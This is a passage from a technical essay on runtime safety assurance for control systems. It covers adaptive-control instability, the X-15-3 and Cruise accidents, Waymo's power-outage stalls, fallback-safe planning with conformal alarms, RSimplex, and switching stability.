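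The drift follows from the update law. Suppose the command is constant and the measured output oscillates around its target with amplitude A. The tracking error contains the same oscillation, so the product of output and error averages A²/2 instead of zero. With γ = 1 and A = 0.5, k_y falls by about 0.125 per second. k_r rises to keep the average output correct, so the gains move along the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y towards the unstable region. Halving A makes the drift four times slower but does not stop it. Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried with a constant command.

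The tracking error gives little warning of instability. With the disturbance at 8 radians per second, the plant's equations imply that the measured output initially oscillates by about 0.55. The oscillation rises to about 0.75, then shrinks to about 0.19 as k_y approaches −17, because stronger feedback suppresses it. An alarm based on the size of the error would be furthest from its threshold shortly before the system became unstable.

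At 16.1 radians per second, the instability has a different cause. The output lags the input by half a cycle, so each correction increases the error. In the simulation with a command at this frequency, the system became unstable while its gains were still well within the stable range from a linear analysis.

Some early simulation results were wrong. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) reported that disturbances of a few millionths caused instability within seconds. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic found errors in those simulations, according to a 1983 report by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues that has the same title as the 1985 paper. The corrected simulations still became unstable, but only with disturbances of ordinary size and often after much more time.

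The 1985 paper also softens the 1983 report's conclusion that the algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. It accepts them where engineers can guarantee stability, for example "by possibly switching to known stable backup controllers", which is the Simplex idea.

### Åström's commentary and the repairs

*A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper* (Åström, 1985) attributes the drift to uninformative data. When the command is constant, every point on a line of gains is an equilibrium, and disturbances push the gains along that line. When the command is sinusoidal, there is only one equilibrium, and its position and stability depend on the frequency. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström suggests adding small perturbations or switching the adaptation off if the command is not informative enough.

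Persistent excitation means keeping the command varied enough to identify the gains. The command's frequency matters as much as its variety. For a sinusoidal command at 8 radians per second, the gains that make the real plant match the reference model are about 1.3 and −5.1, and the system is stable. At 16.1 radians per second, they are 0 and −17, and the system is on the edge of instability. The excitation therefore has to be strongest at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Rohrs and colleagues warn that even then the controller may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

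A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is small enough to be noise. To choose its width, the designer must know how large an error the disturbance can cause. For the disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t and the initial gains, the simple model predicts an oscillation of 0.48, so a dead zone of 0.5 looks sufficient. The real oscillation is 0.55, so k_y starts to drift. In this case the drift would stop at roughly −8, where feedback has reduced the oscillation to less than 0.5. A dead zone also prevents the controller from learning from genuine errors below the threshold.

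Projection keeps the gains inside a fixed range. Limiting k_y to between −10 and 0 would prevent the drift from destabilising this plant, while limits of ±50 would not. The designer can't choose the range from the simple model, because that model has no lower limit on k_y.

All three repairs work when the designer knows something about what the model leaves out, such as the size of the disturbance or the frequency at which the neglected effects begin to matter. Later algorithms can also control this plant. Sumer and Bernstein (2012) report in *Robust sampled-data adaptive control of the Rohrs counterexamples* that their method stabilises it and follows a sinusoidal command. But success on a known counterexample is weak evidence that a method can handle an effect nobody has thought of.

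### The loss of X-15-3

Engineers flew adaptive control systems long before anyone had proved that they would work. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, call the 1950s and 1960s "the brave period", when engineers built a system from an idea and tested it in flight. One such system was the MH-96, which Honeywell originally developed for the X-20 Dyna-Soar. It flew on the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force took to more than six times the speed of sound. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered them. Of the three X-15s, only X-15-3 carried it, and pilots generally rated that aircraft at least as highly as the others.

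On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected X-15-3 during its climb. The aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path, reached a peak altitude of about 81 km, and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an inverted dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented him from raising the nose. The aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

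Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced much of this sequence in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its trajectory near the peak and spun, and the adaptive gains began to cycle. In their account, the fault changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96 could no longer find adequate gains. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre before the peak or the pilot's recovery from the spin.

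They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that limits its gains in a way similar to projection. It completed the flight despite the same fault, and they concluded that all of the programme's nearly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated failure can't support that claim. The modern design allows for an unknown loss of control effectiveness, which is the fault they simulated, so the correct model was again among those available to the controller. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and included a well-tuned fixed controller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better adaptation. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes more cautiously how the interaction between aircraft and controller might have led to the crash.

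NASA later traced the electrical disturbance to a commercial motor in an experiment that engineers had added to a wing pod. The experiment had caused no trouble on earlier flights at lower altitudes, so they assumed it was safe everywhere. In the thin air of this flight, a high-voltage part of the motor arced and disturbed the aircraft's critical electronics. Ground staff did not tell Adams about the faults they saw, and a cockpit instrument modified for another experiment did not show which mode it was in. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise find that failures of power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

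In both accounts, the accident begins with the electrical fault and the adaptive controller hinders the final recovery, but the accounts differ on what happened in between. The 80% loss was an assumption that produced a similar flight, whereas Orr and colleagues worked from reconstructed flight data, so their NASA account is stronger on causes. It also makes the accident a harder case for adaptation, because no setting of the gains could have corrected a misleading instrument or a missing radio message.

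NASA's adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket only adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller. It increases the response when the tracking error is excessive and reduces it when undesirable frequencies appear.

### Judging controllers instead of models

If every model may be wrong, a system could judge its controllers directly by their results instead of choosing among models. Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao proposed this approach, called unfalsified control, in 1997. It is appealing because recorded inputs and outputs can rule out a controller that has never been used.

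Suppose the adaptive plant has settled at u = 1 and y = 2. A controller with gains k_r and k_y would have produced this input only if the command had been

r̃ = (u − k_y y)/k_r

For gains of 1.5 and −1, the command would have been 2, which matches the output, so the system keeps that controller. For gains of 1 and −1, the command would have been 3. That controller would have missed its target by 1, so the system can discard it without trying it or using a plant model.

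Passing the test is weak evidence of safety. Steady data contain no information about fast dynamics, so gains of 20.5 and −20, which also give a command of 2, would pass even though they would make the plant unstable. The problem would appear only after the system started using them. The method's guarantee also requires that at least one controller in the set meet the performance goal and that every unstable controller eventually fail the test.

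Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, apply a related idea to the Rohrs counterexample. The adaptive law proposes gains as usual, and a supervisor tests each controller while it is in use. With recent values counting more than old ones, the supervisor measures the size S of the inputs and outputs before and after a trial, and the controller passes if

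S_after ≤ γ S_before + l

Here γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and l allows for disturbances. The supervisor disqualifies any controller that fails its trial. If they all fail, it readmits them with a longer trial and a larger l, since a good controller may fail a trial that is too short.

Rosa and colleagues divided the range of each gain, from −50 to 50, into steps of 2. Without the supervisor, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t made the system unstable within 500 s. With the supervisor, the system switched controllers twice and remained stable until the end of a 2,000 s run.

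Rosa and colleagues prove that the signals stay bounded if at least one controller in the set stabilises the plant and the disturbances are bounded. The designer needs neither a plant model nor the size of the disturbance bound. This improves on assuming a correct model, because one controller can stabilise many different plants. But a bad controller stays in use for at least one trial, and they acknowledge that the signals may become impractically large before the system switches to a good one. A car near an obstacle could hit it during such a trial.

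### An alarm for "no candidate fits"

A system that compares candidate models only with each other can assign a probability near 1 to a wrong one. Suppose a car's three models assume that full braking slows it at 8, 6 and 4 m/s², but the road is icy and the true figure is 2 m/s². After half a second of full braking, the models predict speed losses of 4, 3 and 2 m/s, and the car measures 1 m/s. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, Bayes' rule gives the 4 m/s² model a probability of more than 99.99%. That model's prediction is still wrong by four standard deviations, and the car needs twice the stopping distance the model predicts.

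*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes a separate alarm for when none of the available models fits. Its design, HYDRA, holds a library of learned models, each validated for a limited range of conditions and then frozen. One component selects or blends the models, while another checks whether the library covers the current conditions. This check combines the size of the residual, how evenly the weight is spread over the models, and how long the mismatch lasts. If the check rejects the whole library, control can pass to a fallback. Engineers add a new model only after tests on separate data show that the existing ones are inadequate.

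Like any check on residuals, the alarm can detect a misfit but not its cause. Its threshold is based on past residuals, so Spotorno and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees a particular false alarm rate. They present no experiments, but they specify results that would count against the design, such as the alarm failing to go off in new conditions or repeatedly going off in familiar ones. The proposal deserves testing because a "none of these" option corrects a clear flaw in relative scoring. However, the alarm still depends on a visible residual, so it would miss the wet road during gentle braking.

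### When no hypothesis explains a person

Researchers have tested a similar alarm for models of people. Fisac and colleagues used low model confidence to widen the margin a robot keeps around a person walking nearby. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses low confidence to detect that none of a robot's hypotheses about what a person wants is correct.

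The robot considers many hypotheses θ, each a set of weights on features such as distance from a table or a laptop. For each θ, it estimates a confidence β that measures how well the hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot flags that none of its hypotheses explains the behaviour well. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

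Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When they tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was among the robot's features, the robot assigned high confidence to the right hypothesis in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which were not among its features, it assigned low confidence to every hypothesis.

The method failed for some demonstrations when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The method can't detect a wrong hypothesis that happens to fit the data. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem with richer sets of hypotheses, because they can explain more behaviour as slight noise. Adding hypotheses therefore makes it more likely that one is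 right, but also makes it harder to notice when all of them are wrong.

In another experiment, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct its movements. The robot compared each push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A push larger than necessary suggested that the person cared about something else, so the robot learned less from it. When people corrected a feature missing from its model, the robot behaved significantly better than when it learned equally from every push, and participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but it still did not learn the missing preference. When the feature was in the model, the two methods performed equally well.

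The robot can often reasonably ignore an unexplained push, because it can carry on with its original task, but it can't do the same with an unexplained loss of grip.

### Why every guarantee needs a bound

All of these replies still need a bound, like Mitsch and Platzer's, on how far the plant may deviate between two samples. Suppose the water tank is at 9 out of 10, with 2 seconds between decisions, and is already draining at its maximum rate of 1. If an unmodelled inflow exceeds 1.5, the tank overflows before the next reading. No learning rule or alarm can prevent this, because the system has no data about the inflow until after the overflow, and the tank can't drain any faster.

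Keeping the level at 5 would protect the tank against an inflow of up to 3.5, but not 4. A large enough deviation can exceed any margin within one cycle. Faster sampling and stronger pumps raise the limit but don't remove it. The designer has to justify the bound on inflow from knowledge of the pipes and valves, because even a long record of small inflows cannot rule out a larger one in the next two seconds.

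## Is there a safe fallback to switch to?

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Driving on was the car's fallback. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

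The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which started to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It stopped 1.78 s after hitting her.

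The software then had to choose between staying put and pulling over, based partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred this from its record of nearby objects just before the impact. The lidar sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the record placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software concluded that this was a side impact, which its rules treated as less severe, and chose to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car moved off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

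Exponent found no sensor, actuator, computer or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback pulled over, as its designers intended after a side impact, but its own environment model was wrong about both the pedestrian and the lane. Verifying the pullover manoeuvre more thoroughly would not have helped, because the conditions for using it did not hold.

A separate check ended the dragging. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the accumulated difference made the software stop the car 5.8 s after the impact. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). This is a good reason to keep runtime monitors working after a fallback takes over.

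Robotaxi companies call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until the software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again by then.

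California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers the software in 950 vehicles, estimates that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so road testing alone was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

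### When staying put blocks the road

Always staying still would not be safe either. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. Two years later, a power cut in the same city showed how much harm stationary cars can do.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger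 fleet.

During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city (Fortune, 2025) and one car can stop several times. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Stopped cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

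Two state regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the incident (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Waymo told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many remote operators it had per car.

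For a single car, stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback, but it depends on somebody answering soon, which may not happen if many cars ask at once. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If a power cut raises demand from 5 requests a minute to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a car that stops waits 15 minutes for an answer.

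The stopped cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent. A safety proof for a single car has a similar gap if its model omits the queue for help and the other cars' fallbacks.

Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars do not need to ask for help at dark signals. This removes one cause of mass stoppages, but others remain. After traffic gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several robotaxis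 could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### Keeping a safe place within reach

A system doesn't need a fallback that works everywhere if it plans its normal operation so that some safe fallback is always available. For example, a drone that lands when its camera fails should fly only where it can reach ground suitable for landing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) turns this idea into a method with a safety proof.

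Some systems use a neural network to estimate part of their state from camera images. If the network fails, the system loses that information. A drone, for example, may still measure its tilt and velocity but not its position. The fallback therefore has to work with the remaining measurements, y = g(x), where x is the full state.

Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set X_R as a part of the safe set in which the system can stay indefinitely using only this measurement. In symbols,

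f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for all x in X_R and all w in W

Here f gives the next state, π_R is the recovery policy that chooses the action, and W is the set of disturbances the designer allows for. For a drone that has landed in an empty field, the recovery policy is to leave the motors off, which doesn't require detecting obstacles.

The recovery set is invariant under the recovery policy, but it is usually much smaller than the recoverable region, which also includes the airborne states from which the drone can still reach the field safely.

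To stay inside the recoverable region, the system uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In each cycle, the software calculates two plans:

- The nominal plan pursues the task and can use the camera.
- The fallback plan uses only the remaining measurements. It must keep the system in the safe set and bring it into the recovery set within T + 1 steps, whatever disturbances from W occur.

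Both plans must start with the same action. Suppose the drone carries out this action and the camera then fails. The new position estimate is useless, but the drone has already completed the first step of a fallback plan based on the last good estimate. It can continue with the second step without knowing its current position.

The software must also be able to find a new pair of plans in every later cycle, a property called recursive feasibility. If a fallback plan exists now, the software can build the next one by dropping the action it has just carried out and adding one action from the recovery policy at the end. The old plan ended in the recovery set, and the added action keeps the system there. The same argument applies to each cycle after that.

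Even a working camera makes small errors, so the designer chooses a set E of tolerable errors in the state estimate. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system always stays safe if it starts with a feasible plan and the estimation error remains in E at every step before the alarm. The error at the moment of the alarm can be any size. But if the alarm comes even one step after the first intolerable error, the system may already have replaced its good fallback plan with one based on a false position.

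Increasing E triggers the fallback less often but makes the system more cautious in normal operation, because the fallback plan has to allow for larger errors.

Two drone simulations show why a fallback has to be planned before the failure. In one, a drone was landing when its vision failed after 1.5 s, and the fallback was to climb into open space. The drone whose plan had kept that climb possible flew away, while one that had planned only for a working camera crashed.

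In the other simulation, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept the landing area on the near side within reach until it found a safe route to the one on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing route only after its camera failed came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the drones a perfect alarm in both simulations, so the results reflect only the planning.

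### Setting the alarm from recorded faults

A real alarm has to use the images to detect that the network's estimate is wrong. Sinha and colleagues take any out-of-distribution score and use conformal prediction to set the threshold above which it triggers the fallback.

The images within one run are too similar to count as independent evidence. The method therefore records many separate runs and takes only one score from each run with a fault, at the first moment when the estimation error leaves E. Call this collection of scores A, and let |A| be the number of scores in it. For a new score a, ignoring ties, the software calculates

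q = (number of scores in A above a + 1) / (|A| + 1)

and raises the alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ sets the tolerated risk of missing a fault.

With 49 recorded faults and δ = 0.1, the alarm sounds when the new score is higher than at least five of the recorded ones. A new fault from the same conditions goes undetected only if its score is among the lowest five of the 50, which has a probability of 10%.

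Combining this alarm with the planner gives the full guarantee:

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

The last term is the total variation distance, which measures how much the situations at the first fault differ between the recorded runs and the new ones. It is zero if the distribution of environments stays the same and the designer recorded the data with the same planner and an alarm that knew the true state. If conditions change in an unknown way, the distance is also unknown, and the guarantee may become meaningless.

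The method also requires the designer to record more than 19 examples of faults for a total risk of 5%, and more than 99 for 1%. With fewer, the alarm can meet the target only by sounding all the time.

### An aircraft that loses the centre line

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests could also include rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. An estimate counted as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 m or 7 degrees. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

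The experiment used 100 recorded runs to set the alarm and another 900 to test it. The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting. Even when the permitted risk was as low as 5%, the system almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a fault. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

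These results are strong evidence that an imperfect detector can be good enough when the planner keeps a safe stop available. They also show that setting the alarm needs far less data than training the network, although the true position had to be known for many images in each of the 100 runs. In up to a fifth of the stops, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway.

Several assumptions must hold before such a system goes into service:

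- The plant model is correct, and disturbances never exceed the assumed limits.
- The measurements used by the fallback remain accurate when the camera fails.
- The designer has found a recovery set and a policy that keeps the system there.
- The system starts in a state from which it can reach that set.
- The recorded runs contain enough faults and represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

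The first two assumptions can fail at the same time as the camera. Heavy rain may blind the camera and make the runway slippery, so the aircraft needs more room to stop than the fallback plan allows. The alarm would detect the fault in time, but the aircraft could no longer stop safely. A designer could include weaker braking in W, but the aircraft would then have to taxi more slowly even in dry weather.

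An exact recovery set can be hard to find even in simple cases. Sinha and colleagues note that in the road-crossing and taxiing tests, estimation errors could make the system appear to have left the recovery set when it had not. The planner might then fail to find a valid plan, so they also triggered the fallback whenever the planner failed.

### A fallback for a damaged plant

Another way to protect the fallback is to design it for a plant that has changed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, present a version of Simplex that tolerates physical damage. They describe the plant as

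dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f_k(x, t)

where x is the state and u the command. The designer knows the matrices A and B, while f_k is an unknown term that changes with each physical failure. Their example is an inverted pendulum on a cart. If damage to a wheel increases friction, f_k gains a force that depends on the cart's speed.

A runtime monitor estimates this unknown term by smoothing the difference between the plant's motion and the motion that Ax + Bu predicts. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate equals a smoothed version of the true term, whatever commands the main controller sends. A software fault in the main controller therefore cannot hide damage to the plant.

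RSimplex keeps the usual Simplex switch and adds a second one for physical damage, which activates the fallback when the estimated damage exceeds a threshold. The system's state must still be inside the fallback's invariant when the switch happens.

Wang and colleagues offer two types of fallback. One uses the monitor's estimate to compensate for the change, and the other is a fast adaptive controller. With either, the plant stays within a known distance of an ideal model, even after several failures. The designer can therefore calculate the fallback's invariant from the ideal model and this distance, without knowing exactly what will break. Preparing several fallbacks enlarges the total region from which the system can recover.

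Suppose a car's fallback is designed to slow it at 5 m/s², so that it stops from 20 m/s in 40 m. On an unexpected downhill slope that pushes the car forward at 1 m/s², an ordinary fallback would slow it at only 4 m/s² and need 50 m. A fallback that estimates the push can brake at 6 m/s² and still stop in about 40 m.

This compensation works only if the brakes can supply the extra force. On the wet road, the tyres cannot deliver more than 4 m/s² of deceleration, however much braking the software commands. The RSimplex model does not cover this case, because f_k depends on the state and the time but not on the command. Wang and colleagues also assume that no sensor or actuator fails and that there is a minimum time between physical failures.

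The designer must also know in advance how large the unknown term can be. For each failure, two numbers b_k and l_k have to satisfy

‖f_k(0, t)‖ ≤ b_k and ‖f_k(x₁, t) − f_k(x₂, t)‖ ≤ l_k ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The first limits the term at the state x = 0, and the second limits how quickly it can change with the state. RSimplex therefore replaces the assumption that the plant is undamaged with the weaker assumption that any damage has a known maximum effect. This is an improvement for wear, friction and similar changes that engineers can measure in advance.

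### Recovering from false sensor readings

RSimplex relies on sensor readings to determine how the plant has changed. If an attacker falsifies those readings, a fallback that uses them can steer the system into danger. Lin Zhang, Xin Chen and colleagues published a recovery method for this case in 2020. It discards the corrupted readings and estimates the system's current state from the last trustworthy state, the plant model and the recorded commands.

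The software then solves a reach-avoid problem, which means finding commands that bring the system to a target set without passing through an unsafe state. If R_k contains every state the system could be in after k steps, the commands must satisfy

R_k ∩ Unsafe = ∅ for every k up to N, and R_N ⊆ Target

Zhang and colleagues use a linear approximation of the plant, which turns the search into a linear program that a standard solver can handle quickly. Recovery is guaranteed if the real plant never differs from the approximation by more than a fixed bound.

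Without trustworthy readings, uncertainty about the system's state grows with time. Suppose an attack on a car's position sensor started 2 s before the alarm, and the model predicts the car's speed to within 0.5 m/s. When the alarm sounds, the car's position is uncertain by 1 m in either direction. If the target is a lay-by with 3 m to spare at each end, the car must reach it within 4 s of the alarm, because after that the uncertainty exceeds 3 m. A slower alarm would leave less time for recovery.

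RSimplex tolerates a changed plant but needs accurate sensors, while attack recovery tolerates false sensor readings but needs an accurate plant model. A system with both would need to know what caused the residual before it could choose between them.

### Fallbacks chosen by language models

Whether a fallback is safe sometimes depends on a judgement that is hard to write down as a set of states. A flat roof may be a good place for a drone to land, but not if the building is on fire. Rohan Sinha and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with AESOP, which uses a large language model to choose among several prepared fallbacks.

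Language models can be too slow for a moving robot, so AESOP works in two stages. A fast detector compares a numerical representation of the current scene with those of normal scenes. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it is dangerous and which fallback would be best. Meanwhile, the planner keeps all the fallbacks available long enough for the language model to respond.

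The fast detector recognised anomalies more accurately than GPT models that reasoned about each scene in words, even when the detector used a much smaller language model. The team demonstrated the complete approach on drones and self-driving cars. This is a sensible use of a language model because the model doesn't have to control the vehicle directly or answer within one control cycle.

Waiting for the model's answer restricts the system's movements. If a drone flies at 10 m/s and the model needs 2 s to choose a landing place, the drone travels 20 m before it gets the answer. Every candidate landing place must still be reachable from that point. If two of them are too far apart, the drone has to slow down or give one up before the model has chosen.

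FORTRESS, which Milan Ganai and colleagues presented in 2025, generates fallbacks instead of choosing from a fixed list. Occasionally during normal operation, models that process images and text identify possible places to go and anticipate what could go wrong. When an alarm sounds, FORTRESS uses these results to identify dangerous areas and quickly plans a route around them.

In tests on artificial scenes and on data from a walking robot, FORTRESS distinguished safe from unsafe situations more accurately than slow reasoning models that had to respond on the spot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulated city flights and on a real drone.

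Both methods reduce the need for designers to foresee every emergency. However, a planner's proof covers only the route to the chosen place, not the model's classification of that place as safe. If the model fails to detect people on a roof, the drone can follow a correct plan and land on them. The Cruise car had the same weakness, because its software misidentified the collision and then carried out a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable in other circumstances.

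### Staying safe while the mission becomes impossible

A system can stay in its safe set and still make its mission impossible. In temporal logic, safety has the form □safe (always safe) and a mission has the form ◇done (eventually done), often with a deadline or a limited supply of energy. A safety monitor checks only the first, so it won't warn that the mission is becoming unachievable.

Suppose a delivery drone has enough charge for 20 minutes of flight and needs 12 to reach its destination. Shortly after take-off, an oversensitive alarm makes it land, and landing and climbing back use 3 minutes of charge. The drone can still complete the delivery after two such interruptions, with 14 minutes left, but not after a third, which leaves it with 11. Every landing is safe, and no safety monitor detects a problem.

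Mission-level runtime assurance would also check, before each switch, whether the system could still finish its task after using a given fallback. If several fallbacks were equally safe, it would choose one that let the system finish. The drone might land beside a charging station, for example, instead of in the nearest field. If no safe fallback let the system finish, it could at least report this early so that somebody could send another drone.

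A mission check should choose only among fallbacks that have already passed the safety check, and the safety check must include people outside the vehicle. Cruise's software was designed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, according to the company's recall report. Clearing the lane serves both aims in many crashes, but the aims conflicted when a person was under the car. For a robotaxi in a power cut, the safety check should also consider whether stopping would block an ambulance behind it.

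## Can the switch itself make the system unsafe?

A system can raise its alarm in time, have a good controller to switch to, and still crash because of the switch itself. Repeated switching can make errors grow even if each controller would remove them on its own. A single switch is enough to cause harm if the new controller takes over in a state it cannot handle.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

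Suppose a drone has to hover above a marker. It is x metres east and y metres north of it, and the software sets its velocity in both directions. Two controllers are available:

A: dx/dt = −0.5x + y, dy/dt = −4x − 0.5y
B: dx/dt = −0.5x + 4y, dy/dt = −x − 0.5y

These are the matrices A = [−0.5, 1; −4, −0.5] and B = [−0.5, 4; −1, −0.5], with rows separated by semicolons. Each controller on its own brings the drone back along an inward spiral. One loop takes 3.1 s and reduces the distance to about a fifth of what it was. The loops are oval. Under A they are twice as long from north to south as from east to west, and under B the reverse is true.

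Now let the software use A whenever x and y have opposite signs, and B otherwise. The drone starts 1 m east of the marker, moving south.

| Time | Position (x, y) | Distance from marker | Controller that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (1, 0) | 1 m | A |
| 0.79 s | (0, −1.35) | 1.35 m | B |
| 1.57 s | (−1.82, 0) | 1.82 m | A |
| 2.36 s | (0, 2.46) | 2.46 m | B |
| 3.14 s | (3.33, 0) | 3.33 m | A |

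Each controller acts only during the quarter of its loop that carries the drone outwards, and the system switches to the other controller just before the loop would bring the drone back in. The distance therefore more than triples with every turn. The harm comes entirely from the timing of the switches, because with the opposite rule each quarter turn would reduce the distance to about a third, faster than either controller does alone.

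### A measure that falls under every controller

Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system runs, much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. If the same function decreases under every controller, it is called a common Lyapunov function, and the system is stable however often it switches between them.

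If the 4 in each of the drone's controllers were a 1, the loops would be circles and x² + y² would be a common Lyapunov function, meaning that it would decrease under both controllers. The software could then safely switch at any moment. The actual A and B have no common Lyapunov function, because it would have to keep decreasing while the drone in the table keeps moving further away.

### Waiting between switches

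Without a common function, each controller can still have its own. For the drone, these are

V_A = 4x² + y² and V_B = x² + 4y²

While A is in control, V_A falls exponentially at a rate of λ = 1 per second, and V_B does the same under B. Switching can cause trouble because it changes which function applies. At (0, −1.35), for example, V_A is 1.8 but V_B is 7.3. Neither function is ever more than μ = 4 times the other.

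If a controller stays in charge for τ seconds and the software then switches, the new function starts at no more than

μ e^(−λτ)

times the value the old one had at the start of that stay. This factor is below 1 if

τ > ln μ / λ

For the drone, ln 4 / 1 is 1.39, so 1.4 s between switches is long enough. This minimum interval is called the dwell time. In the table, the switches were 0.79 s apart and the factor was 1.8. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains this in terms of energy. Each switch may add some, and slow switching leaves time for it to dissipate.

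A fixed minimum is stricter than necessary, since a few quick switches do no lasting harm if a quiet period follows. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that stable linear systems remain stable if switching is slow on average. The number of switches N in any period of length T has to satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ_avg

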